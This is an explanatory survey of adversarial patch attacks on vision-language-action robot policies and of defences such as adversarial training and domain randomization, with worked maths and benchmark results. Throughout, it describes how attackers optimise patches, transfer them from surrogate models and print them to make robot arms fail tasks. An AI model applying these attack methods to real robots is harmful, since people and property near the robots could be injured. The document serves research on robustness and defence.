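# Adversarial training of vision-language-action robot policies

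## How end-to-end robot policies work and what adversarial training does

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is one neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movement commands for a robot. Developers start from a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large amounts of images and text, and train it further on recordings of people operating robots. Such a policy is called "end-to-end" because no separate program recognises the objects or plans the path. There is also no check between the image and the movement command, so a misleading image can affect the arm directly.

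Adversarial training comes from image classification. A search procedure alters each training input, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network then trains on the altered input. Researchers now apply it to VLA policies because a printed patch in the camera's view or a slightly changed image can make a policy fail at a task it otherwise completes.

### One control step

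*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source policy of the same name, with seven billion parameters, that later work on attacks and defences often studies. At each control step, the policy receives the instruction and one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. It receives no earlier frames, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, so it has no memory of how the scene looked earlier.

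The vision encoder first turns the image into 256 feature vectors, each a list of numbers that describes one small square region. OpenVLA's encoder combines features from two pretrained networks, SigLIP for the meaning of what is in view and DINOv2 for spatial detail. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model, Llama 2, uses for words. The language model processes the image vectors and the instruction together and produces seven tokens, one at a time: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper.

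Each token stands for a number. For each dimension of movement, OpenVLA divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training actions into 256 equal bins and assigns each bin a token, replacing the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. A policy's action head is the part that turns internal features into movement commands. In OpenVLA, the language model's output layer is the action head. After the robot moves, the camera takes a new image and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on a single consumer graphics card.

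The policy outputs discrete tokens, so a slight change to the image may leave all seven the same. If a token does change, its new value need not be close to the old one, because the training loss treats the bins as unrelated words.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took another route. Their policy, π0, joins a vision-language model of three billion parameters to a separate action head of 300 million, the "action expert". It takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and it produces a chunk of 50 future actions as continuous numbers. The method is flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action by small moves. Take a demonstrated action A and some random noise z, and mix them:

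mixture = τA + (1 − τ)z, with τ between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the action)

The network receives the mixture and the observation and learns to output A − z, the velocity that leads from the noise z to the action A. (Black and colleagues print this target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions; differentiating the mixture gives A − z.) For example, if the demonstrated value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, then the mixture is −0.1 and the target velocity is 1.2. Moving at 1.2 for the remaining 0.75 arrives at 0.8. To act, π0 starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of 0.1 in τ, computing a new velocity at each step.

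OpenVLA-OFT, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025), keeps the OpenVLA base but changes how it produces actions. It outputs all its numbers in one pass instead of token by token, predicts actions for eight time steps at once, and replaces the tokens with continuous values. A small action head learns to produce these values by minimising the absolute difference from the demonstration. Throughput rose from 4.2 to about 110 actions a second. With the same inputs, average success on the LIBERO benchmark rose from 76.5% to 95.3%, and the first two changes alone raised it to 90.2%. Adding a wrist camera and the robot's joint state as inputs brought success to 97.1%, the figure in the paper's abstract. Predicting several actions at once also affects robustness, because OpenVLA-OFT executes all eight before it processes another image, so one bad image determines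 the robot's next eight movements.

According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most current policies use a vision-language model of two to four billion parameters and produce actions either as discrete tokens or through a diffusion or flow-matching head. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the layout all these designs share, in which the action is a function of the encoded image and the encoded instruction. Whatever disturbs the encoded image therefore reaches every later stage. Retraining the image encoder is also delicate, because it may lose some of the robust features it learned from web data, but *OpenVLA* reports that freezing it gave clearly worse robot control than training it with the rest of the model.

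### Imitation, and how a small error grows

All three policies learn by behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. The training data pair each recorded observation with the action the human operator took, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and recorded actions at each step. Training never exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes.

When the robot is in use, the policy's actions affect what it sees next. If the gripper ends up two centimetres too far left, the next image shows a scene that no skilled operator would have produced, and the policy has had little training on such scenes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives this as the reason errors compound. Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability p at each step of an episode of H steps. The chance of at least one mistake is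 at most pH, and if the policy never recovers, a mistake can spoil up to H steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most on the order of pH². Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this bound. With p at 0.1% and 200 steps, about 18% of episodes contain a mistake.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the squared term as the inability to get back on track, and shows that in the worst case a learner cannot avoid it even by querying the expert during training. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a better result for tasks where recovering from a mistake lowers performance by at most a fixed amount μ. This would cover a bowl that slips back onto the table, but not one that falls to the floor. In such tasks, a procedure called DAgger, which lets the learner ask the expert what to do in the states it actually reaches, reduces the factor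 H² to μH. How much of this occurs in practice is less settled. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) acknowledges that errors compounded in many experiments, but cautions that the advantage of learning with an expert available may partly have causes other than task length.

VLA policies are sensitive to errors in their actions. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the actions of π0 on LIBERO. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum value cut the success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% cut it to zero. They attribute the collapse to errors growing quadratically. This is plausible, but noise on every action would also ruin a precise grasp even if errors didn't accumulate.

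### Training on the worst input

For a classifier, an adversarial example is an input that looks practically the same as a correctly labelled one but receives a different label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that nobody has a workable definition of "looks the same". Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, which limits how far the attacker may change the input. A common budget lets every pixel change by at most ε, while a patch attack may change pixels completely, but only inside a small area. A robot policy outputs actions instead of labels, so the natural counterpart is an input within the budget for which the predicted action differs from the right one.

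Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training input, y the correct answer, θ the network's weights, δ the change to the input and L the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. A network with a small value of this objective would, on average over the data, withstand every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of, but would have no guarantee against attacks outside it.

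Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for a pixel budget of ε goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting change δ within the budget.
2. Run the network on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, leaving the weights alone.
3. Move each entry of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
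4. Project: cut back any entry that has gone beyond +ε or −ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then train the weights on x + δ.

A model with two inputs that predicts the movement 2x₁ − x₂ illustrates this. For the input (0.5, 0.3), it predicts 0.7, while the demonstrated movement is 0.6, so the squared error is 0.01. Each input can change by at most 0.1, the step size is 0.06 and, for simplicity, the change δ starts at zero. The gradient of the error with respect to the inputs is 2 × (0.7 − 0.6) × (2, −1) = (0.4, −0.2). Its signs are plus and minus, so the first step gives δ = (0.06, −0.06), which is within the limit, and projection leaves it unchanged. On the new input (0.56, 0.24), the model predicts 0.88 and the error is 0.078, nearly eight times the original. A second step would give δ = (0.12, −0.12), which projection cuts back to (0.1, −0.1). The prediction becomes 1.0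 and the error 0.16, the largest possible within the limit.

The outer step then trains on the worst input. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves the weights from (2, −1) to (1.952, −1.016), and the largest error within the budget falls from 0.16 to about 0.135. The worst input shifts whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this should work in general. Mądry and colleagues justify this step with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for their networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

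The quality of the search matters a great deal. An older shortcut takes a single step of full size ε, and networks trained on such examples with a large budget learned to handle only that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a stronger attack of 20 steps. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training. Those figures no longer show what classifiers can do, but adversarial training still increases robustness and reduces ordinary accuracy. It is also still slow, because every PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at typically more than tenfold.

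They also proposed a way to set the exchange rate between the two goals. Their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over x′ in the budget of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the network's output. The first term is the clean loss. The second asks for something weaker than a correct answer on the altered input: the output there should match the output on the original. In the small model above, with squared error throughout, the clean term is 0.01 and the second is (1.0 − 0.7)² = 0.09, so a weight of 6 makes the robustness term 54 times as large as the clean one. The search has to start from a slightly altered input, because at x′ = x the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

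On CIFAR-10, raising the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7%. For classifiers, the second term usually measures the gap between two sets of label probabilities, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). A policy with continuous actions needs a distance between actions or velocities instead, and the name TRADES is used more loosely for such policies. Guo and colleagues describe their objective for π0 as TRADES, but its second term compares the disturbed output with a target built from the recorded action, not with the policy's own undisturbed output.

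### LIBERO, and what counts as success

Most experiments on defended policies use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots learn one task after another. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and only the bowl's location identifies the right one. Object changes which item the robot must pick up and place. Goal changes what the robot must do with the same objects in the same layout, and Long has longer tasks. Every task comes with 50 human demonstrations.

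The simulator counts an attempt as successful if all the task's conditions on the objects, such as On(bowl, plate) or Open(drawer), become true before time runs out. It gives no partial credit, and an arm that pushes other objects around still succeeds if the bowl ends up on the plate. Kim and colleagues ran 500 attempts per suite, 50 for each task. If the attempts are independent, chance alone moves a success rate near 50% by about four percentage points either way, and one near 95% by about two, so a defence's reported gain of three points may be due to chance. They also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best, which biases the results slightly upwards.

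Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack, has no fixed relation to a robot's task success rate, because the images are separate trials while a robot's steps depend on one another. Suppose an attacked policy has a 99% chance of acting correctly at each of 200 steps. If errors are independent and any one of them is fatal, only about 13% of attempts succeed. If the policy can recover from every error, nearly all attempts succeed. Errors under attack are unlikely to be independent, since a patch stays in view and can push the arm the same way at every step. Timing also matters, because a one-centimetre deviation that is harmless in free space can make the task fail if it happens during the grasp.

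PGD needs a gradient, and the simulator's success-or-failure result at the end of an episode supplies none, so researchers maximise the loss at single recorded steps as a proxy for task failure. In a pilot study on flow matching, Guo and colleagues found that the success rate fell as the loss rose, with a correlation of −0.95. That is encouraging, but it does not establish that the change which raises the loss most also causes the most task failures. The recorded steps are also a limited sample, because they come from demonstrations in which the robot was on course, whereas an attack does much of its damage after the robot has gone off course. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises and learns from the outcome, can reach those off-course states. For a policy trained only by imitation, the training loss is little evidence of robustness until someone runs whole tasks and compares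 attacked success (the share of attempts completed under a named attack) with clean success (the share completed without interference).

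## Stating the attack and measuring the undefended policy

A policy's success rate under attack is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. Researchers use a threat statement to specify which input the attacker changes, by how much, what the attacker knows about the model, and what the attacker wants to happen.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) states its attack clearly. The attacker can place one patch in the robot's view, but cannot change the policy's weights, its training data, the robot's state or the instruction. The patch must fit in a limited region of the image but can have any content. The attacker has either white-box access, and can compute gradients through the policy, or black-box access, and can only submit images and instructions and observe the predicted actions. The attacker wants the policy to output one particular action whenever the patch is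 in view.

That makes it a targeted attack. Most of the attacks below are untargeted, meaning that any task failure counts as a success for the attacker. The task success rate directly measures how well an untargeted attack works, but it is not enough for a targeted attack, because a robot can fail the task without doing what the attacker wanted.

### Four ways to alter what the robot sees

| Form of attack | What changes | Usual limit | What the attacker has to reach |
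|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | All pixels in one small region, by any amount | Area of the patch | A surface in the camera's view |
| Small pixel changes | Every pixel, slightly | Largest change per pixel | The image data between camera and policy |
| Camera interference | The signal that the sensor records | Strength and duration | The camera, from nearby or at a distance |
| Textured object | The surface of a solid object | Size of the object | The robot's workspace |

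Rewording the instruction is a separate kind of attack with limits of its own.

Xu and colleagues consider small pixel changes often impractical against a physical robot, because the attacker usually cannot edit the camera's pixels. An attacker who has broken into the robot's computer could edit them, but might then also be able to change the movement commands directly. Camera interference, as in the Phantom Menace sensor attacks, needs no access to the computer but gives the attacker less precise control over the image. Patches and textured objects only have to be placed in the scene, which is why most adversarial work on VLA policies concerns them.

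### From a digital patch to a printed one

Let x be the camera image, δ the patch and m a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mδ

where the multiplication works pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the pixel keeps its value. Where m is 1, the patch replaces it completely. The perturbation budget is therefore the area of the mask. A common choice is 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or 5% of the area. A patch of this size touches between 16 and 25 of OpenVLA's 256 image regions. The damage spreads further, because the network exchanges information between regions.

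A patch optimised for one exact position may stop working as soon as the camera moves. Attackers therefore maximise the average damage over random changes to the patch, a technique known as expectation over transformation:

maximise over δ: E over x and T of J((1 − m_T)x + m_T T(δ))

Here T is a random change such as a rotation, a shift or a difference in lighting, m_T is the mask for the patch's new position, and J is the attacker's measure of damage. At each step the optimiser samples several values of T, computes the gradient for each and updates δ using the average gradient. Suppose patch A raises J by 10 at one angle in ten and has no effect at the others, while patch B raises J by 3 at every angle. A's average increase is 1 and B's is 3, so B scores higher in the search, although A does more damage at its best angle.

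*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) averages each update over eight such versions, with random rotation, shear, brightness, contrast and noise. These changes only roughly imitate a printed patch and leave out, for example, the robot's arm passing in front of it. Policies with two cameras add another difficulty, because one printed patch would appear in both views, at positions that depend on the geometry of the scene. Xu and colleagues instead pasted a separate patch onto each camera's image, so their results for such policies apply to an attacker who controls both images, not to one who can only place a printed patch in the scene.

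### What the main attacks optimise

The attacks differ mainly in how much of the model the attacker needs to know. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) assumed full access in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, which Xu and colleagues regard as the first systematic study of patches against VLA policies. Its Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) maximises the error in the robot's action, because larger movements tend to be more dangerous. For each dimension of movement under attack, UADA finds the permitted value furthest from the demonstrated one. If the range is −1 to 1 and the demonstrated value is 0.3, the target is −1. To keep the gradient smooth, UADA pulls a softened version of the predicted action towards that target. A second attack, UPA, disturbs the direction of the hand's movement, and a third forces the robot towards a chosen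 trajectory. The attacks reduced success on simulated tasks by up to 100%.

Xu and colleagues' Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) requires the encoders' weights but not the language model's, and it requires no knowledge of the robot. It searches for a patch that moves the image features as far as possible from their values without the patch, and that also changes how closely those features match the words of the instruction. Although EDPA never computes an action, it reduced OpenVLA's success on LIBERO to zero, slightly lower than UADA did in the same experiments. Hiding the action head therefore gives little protection if the vision encoder is public.

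An attacker without the victim's weights can optimise a patch on another model (a surrogate) and hope that it also works on the victim. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that a linear map from the surrogate's visual features to the victim's explained about 65% of the variance, so a patch that displaces one set of features will probably displace the other. Their attack, UPA-RFAS, pushes the surrogate's features away from their normal values, draws the attention of the instruction's words to the patch, and makes the patch resemble common action words such as "put" and "open" instead of the current instruction. During the search, it also adds small pixel changes that counteract the patch, to imitate a surrogate that has had some adversarial training.

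The patch cut an OpenVLA-OFT policy's success rate from 98.25% to 5.75% when the surrogate was a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. A patch optimized with the best earlier objective left it at 41.25%. OpenVLA-OFT is derived from OpenVLA, so the attacked policy was not very different from the surrogate. With a surrogate trained on real-world recordings, the patch was weaker and left success at 40.25%. Lu and colleagues call this setting "physical", but the attacked policy still ran in the LIBERO simulator.

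Optimised patches often look like parts of a robot arm, although the objective does not require it. Xu and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder has overfitted to the arm, which appears in every image from a third-person camera. In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose more specifically that a policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that an arm-like patch gives it the wrong starting point. Their attack suppresses the features of the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble both the arm's appearance and words such as "claw". Across 12 victim models, the average failure rate was 63.68%, at least 42 percentage points higher than with earlier attacks.

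Fu and colleagues support their explanation with attention maps, which are weak evidence because a model can attend to a region without basing its action on it. They give more convincing evidence in a simpler test, where an ordinary, unoptimised picture of a robot arm did more damage than several of the optimised patches.

Pang and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to any VLA policy, only to the public vision-language model from which developers built the victim policy. For OpenVLA, this base model is Prismatic-7B. The attacker's patch disrupts the base model's visual features and suppresses traces of the objects and relations named in the instruction. It lowered OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 68.8% to 33.2%. A patch from LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but not its vision encoder, left success at 43.8%. One from PaliGemma, which shares neither component,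 left it at 48.7%, about the same as with random noise. Much of the transferred weakness seems to lie in the vision encoder.

An attacker may also be limited to seeing only part of the episode. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker use internal information from the model but only the first frames of an attempt, after which the patch stays fixed. OpenVLA failed in 59% of attempts on average when the attacker saw 10 frames, and in 81% when it saw 30. Attempts can last from 220 to 520 steps, so the attack can succeed after the attacker sees only a small part of one. Some of these failures would have happened without the patch, since OpenVLA normally fails about a quarter of its LIBERO attempts.

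### The random-patch control

A patch can also make a robot fail by covering the bowl it should pick up. To separate this from the effect of the optimisation, researchers repeat the test with a random-noise patch of the same size, placed the same way. The table gives the average percentage success over the four LIBERO suites. The UADA and EDPA rows come from Xu and colleagues, and the ancestor rows from Pang and colleagues.

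| Attack | Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | 74.7 | 53.3 | 2.6 |
| EDPA | OpenVLA | 74.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2 | 85.7 | 35.2 |
| EDPA | π0 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 53.9 |
| Ancestor | OpenVLA | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Ancestor | UniVLA | 93.1 | 67.6 | 46.0 |
| Ancestor | π0.5 | 96.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 |

Pang and colleagues use a random patch as the control for their optimised one. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeds in 79.4% of attempts with no patch, 66.2% with the random patch and 39.0% with the optimised patch. Of the 40.4 points lost in total, 13.2 come from having any noisy square in the image and 27.2 from the optimisation. If each rate is based on 500 independent attempts, chance could move the 27.2 by about six points either way, which is too little to explain the effect.

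The same calculation gives a different result on the Long suite, where the attack lowers success from 49.4% to 13.2% but a random patch alone lowers it to 21.5%. The optimisation therefore accounts for only 8.3 of the 36.2 points lost.

The choice of control also matters a little. Random noise is an unusual thing to see on a kitchen table, so Pang and colleagues also tried a plain grey square. On Spatial, the square was slightly more harmful than noise, with 62.0% success. Measured against the square, the optimisation accounts for 23.0 points of the drop in success.

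Pang and colleagues offer two reasons for π0.5's resistance: its training changed much of the ancestor's network, and its flow-matching action head smooths out disturbances over several steps. Their experiments do not separate the two. The result also does not show that flow-matching policies are safe in general, because π0 also has a flow-matching action head and lost 31 points to EDPA, an attack in which the attacker had the encoder's weights.

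Lu and colleagues' main results do not include a random patch to measure the effect of occlusion, although they did choose positions that avoid covering objects. Their comparisons with older patches help estimate that effect. In one setting, success was 98.25% with no patch, 91.25% with one of the older patches, and 40.25% with UPA-RFAS. If the patches had the same size and position, occlusion can explain at most about seven percentage points of the drop.

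Solid objects can also lower a policy's success rate. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the texture of a sphere with a radius of 3 cm and placed it at random in the workspace of a two-armed robot. They had no access to the policy's gradients, so they estimated them from how its behaviour changed when they varied the texture slightly. They attacked π0 and RDT, a policy that generates actions by diffusion, on 13 simulated tasks such as opening a laptop. Average success fell by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points, depending on the policy and the difficulty setting. They also printed the sphere and tested it on five tasks with a real robot, where π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% and RDT's from 43.2% to 17.6%.

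Yang and colleagues should have tested a plain sphere, but they report no such test. In their simulator's hard mode, random lighting, materials and irrelevant objects lower π0's success by about 41 points without any attack, so ordinary clutter can do as much harm as the sphere did. Their test of the attack's separate parts is a partial substitute. When they optimised the texture only to make the arm's motion jerky, the sphere lowered success by 8 to 12 points. A plain sphere would probably lower it by no more than that, so most of the loss would be due to the texture. On the easy tasks, π0 lost 39.9 points when all three cameras could see the sphere and 18.6 when only one could.

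### After the patch is gone

All these figures are for attacks that last the whole attempt. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the patch disappears. They attacked OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA, saved the simulator's state at set points, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for the remaining time. They counted time in action chunks of eight movements, starting when the patch clearly began to alter the actions.

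With the patch in view throughout, the policy's success rate on the Long suite was 9%, against 91% without it. When Wu and colleagues removed the patch five chunks (two seconds of movement) after the attack took hold, the policy completed 36.2% of the attempts. It completed 95.7% after a random patch and 100% after no patch, so a lack of time does not explain the difference.

Wu and colleagues tested whether a hostile patch does more harm than a random one simply because it causes larger errors. They added errors to the actions of unattacked robots, of the same size as those the hostile patch had caused. The robots succeeded in 89.9% of attempts when each chunk's error had a new random direction, and in 87.0% when the direction stayed the same for the whole episode. The second figure is 50.7 points higher than the 36.2% success rate under the hostile patch (95% confidence interval 37.7 to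 62.3). The Goal suite gave a similar gap of 46.1 points.

The patch must therefore lead the robot into situations that are unusually hard for the policy, but Wu and colleagues could not identify what makes them hard. No object left the workspace and every failure was a timeout, so a better policy could probably still have recovered. Their evidence comes from one type of attack on two simulated suites, with the patch at a fixed position in the image. A smaller test on the original OpenVLA gave a similar result. After five chunks, the recovery rate was 39.4 points lower with the adversarial patch than with a random one.

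Recovery drops sharply as intervention is delayed. On the Long suite, it fell from 77.9% when the patch disappeared at the onset of the attack to 64.9% when it disappeared after two chunks and 36.2% after five. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of the policy on states produced by the attack and switched to it while the patch was still in view. This version completed 47.4% of attempts when it took over after one chunk and 20.5% after five.

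## Choosing between random variation and worst-case search

A developer who wants a policy to withstand disturbances has to decide which disturbed inputs to train it on. Domain randomization sets the lighting, camera position, textures or friction at the start of each training episode by drawing random values from ranges the designer chose in advance. Adversarial training instead searches for the change that lowers the current policy's performance most. This search takes more computation, and it is unnecessary for some kinds of disturbance.

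### Average loss and largest loss

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, define domain randomization for reinforcement learning as maximising the expected return over a distribution of conditions. For a policy that learns from demonstrations, the two objectives are:

domain randomization: min over θ of E over x and ξ of L(θ, x_ξ, y)

adversarial training: min over θ of E over x [ max over δ in the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

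Here ξ is a randomly drawn set of conditions and x_ξ is the same scene under those conditions. Suppose policy A has a loss of 0.1 in 95% of lighting conditions and 2.0 in the other 5%, while policy B has a loss of 0.3 in all of them. Domain randomization would favour A because its average loss is lower (0.195 against 0.3), while worst-case training would favour B because its maximum loss is lower (0.3 against 2.0).

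The average is the right measure if nobody chooses the conditions and the designer's ranges resemble the place where the robot will work, but a poor one if an attacker can bring about the bad 5%. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* that the average can also be unacceptable without an attacker, when safety depends on conditions too rare to affect it. Worst-case training needs no estimate of how often each condition occurs, but it needs a limit on how much they can change. If the limit is too narrow, the policy stays exposed to ordinary conditions outside it, and if it is too wide, the policy becomes overly cautious.

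Random variation adds little computation to each update, because the network still makes one forward and one backward pass. Most of the extra work is in producing the data. Blurring or recolouring a recorded image takes almost no computation, but showing the same demonstration from a new camera angle requires rendering the scene again in a simulator. PGD with seven steps needs no new scenes, but it makes eight pairs of forward and backward passes per update instead of one. It also needs a gradient with respect to whatever it changes. Backpropagation through the network provides this gradient for pixels, but ordinary simulators don't provide one for camera position or table friction.

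### Why random pixel noise is not a substitute for an attack

Take the policy's output along one direction of movement, and suppose that it is a linear function of the image, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all d pixel values. An attacker may change each value by at most ε. The best attack adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative, so that every pixel pushes the output the same way. The output then moves by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their absolute values average √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ, and therefore

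worst change ≈ 0.8 × ε × σ × d

Random noise of the same strength adds or subtracts ε at each pixel by the toss of a coin. Most of these pushes cancel out, and what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

typical random change ≈ ε × σ × √d

The worst change is 0.8√d times the typical random one, where d is the number of values in the image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388 and the ratio is roughly 310. If random noise typically moves the predicted hand position by 0.1 mm, the worst pattern within the same limit moves it by 31 mm.

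Drawing more random samples hardly helps, since the most harmful of a billion random patterns would move the hand by only about 0.6 mm. Stronger noise doesn't solve the problem either, because it would need to reach about 2,480 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale to match an attack with a limit of 8.

For a policy with no error on the original image, random noise adds an average of 0.01 mm² to the squared error, while the attack adds 961 mm². Training on the noise therefore does little to change the weights that the attack exploits, so it gives little protection.

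The figure of 310 is a rough guide, because a real network is not linear and its sensitivity to the pixels does not follow a Gaussian distribution. For any linear function, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when only one pixel value matters, to √d, when all weights have the same size. If the policy responded to just 1% of the pixel values, with Gaussian weights for those, the ratio would be about 31. The figure also does not translate into a ratio of task failures.

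For a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, which has 7,500 values, the same formula gives a ratio of about 69. The gap is also large in experiments with patches. In tests by Pang and colleagues, OpenVLA succeeded in about half its attempts with a random patch. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), it succeeded in between 0% and 7% of attempts with a VLA-Hijack patch, depending on the suite, although the patch was optimised only on the Spatial suite.

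### Changes that a few numbers describe

Six numbers describe a camera's position and orientation. With d = 6, the formula gives a ratio of about 2, so a typical random change does about half as much harm as the worst one. Moving each number up or down by a fixed amount gives only 64 combinations, and a program can try them all. Overall brightness and the direction of a lamp also take only a few numbers to describe. For such changes, random sampling can come close to the worst case.

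This holds only while few conditions vary. If a policy fails only when every condition is in the worst tenth of its range, one random draw in 100 lands there with two conditions, but only one in a million does with six. Muratore and colleagues warn that the work needed to estimate performance over the conditions grows exponentially with their number, and they recommend starting with a small set that matters for the task. Even if sampling finds the bad combination, it barely affects the average loss, so training may not fix the failure.

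Wider ranges can also make learning harder. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to balance a pole on a cart while the background colour varied. With an eighth of all colours in the range, the network learned more slowly than one that saw only a white background. With half of all colours, it also ended with a worse score. In a car-racing task with the full range of colours, the network failed to learn.

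Slaoui and colleagues proposed training on one background and adding a penalty to the loss:

λ × E‖f(s) − f(φ(s))‖²

Here s is the image, φ(s) is the same image with a random change of colour, f gives the features in the network's last hidden layer, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES, but uses a random change instead of the worst one. The method succeeded on the racing task. It relies on the right action staying the same when the colour changes, whereas a change in friction or in the robot's starting position can change the right action. The networks were small and learned from scratch, so a VLA policy with a pretrained vision encoder may cope better with wide ranges of variation.

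### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested random variation on VLA policies at a larger scale. It varied seven things in the 40 LIBERO tasks: the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image quality and the layout of the objects. The changes to image quality, which the paper calls "sensor noise", are four kinds of blur plus fog, not random pixel values. Some of the ranges are wide, with the camera up to twice as far away as normal. Fei and colleagues removed the variants that all or most of their test models solved, so the remaining 10,030 test tasks are harder than a random draw from the same ranges.

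High scores on the original LIBERO benchmark gave little indication of how policies would perform when conditions changed. π0 completes 94.2% of ordinary LIBERO attempts, but it completed 13.8% with a changed camera viewpoint and 6.0% with a changed starting pose.

To build a training set, Fei and colleagues replayed the original LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept only the replays that still completed the task. They made 4,000 trajectories for each of five kinds of variation and 2,400 with extra objects on the table, and more than 20,000 remained after filtering. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the mixture for 100,000 updates. The table compares the resulting policy's success rate (%) with that of an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on the four original suites.

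| Variation in the test | Original training | Mixed fine-tuning | Present in the added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6 | 92.8 | Yes |
| Blur and fog | 78.6 | 89.3 | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | Extra objects only |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 | No |
| Instruction wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | Yes |
| Background textures | 91.0 | 93.9 | Yes |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | Yes |
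| All tests | 67.9 | 79.5 | |

The 37.2-point gain for camera viewpoints is far too large to be due to chance, but it is measured against the same kind of policy. π0-Fast, a version of π0 that outputs discrete tokens, scored 65.1% without the added data. The wrist camera matters at least as much as the training. In the same test, OpenVLA-OFT trained suite by suite scored 56.4% with a wrist camera and 10.4% without one, probably because the test moves only the third-person camera.

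The policy still failed about 70% of the attempts with a changed starting pose, which shows the limit of the method. Fei and colleagues left pose changes out of the training data because they could not automatically generate reliable trajectories for them. A recorded movement that begins in one place usually won't work from another. The replays therefore mostly gave the policy new views of the same movements.

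Some of the other test conditions are close to the training conditions. The training and test views are 5° apart on a sphere around the scene, and the blur and fog differ only in their settings. Scores on these conditions measure how well the policy handles kinds of variation included in training, not new kinds. The comparison also lacks a score for the fine-tuned policy on unaltered scenes, so any drop in its success rate on them is unknown.

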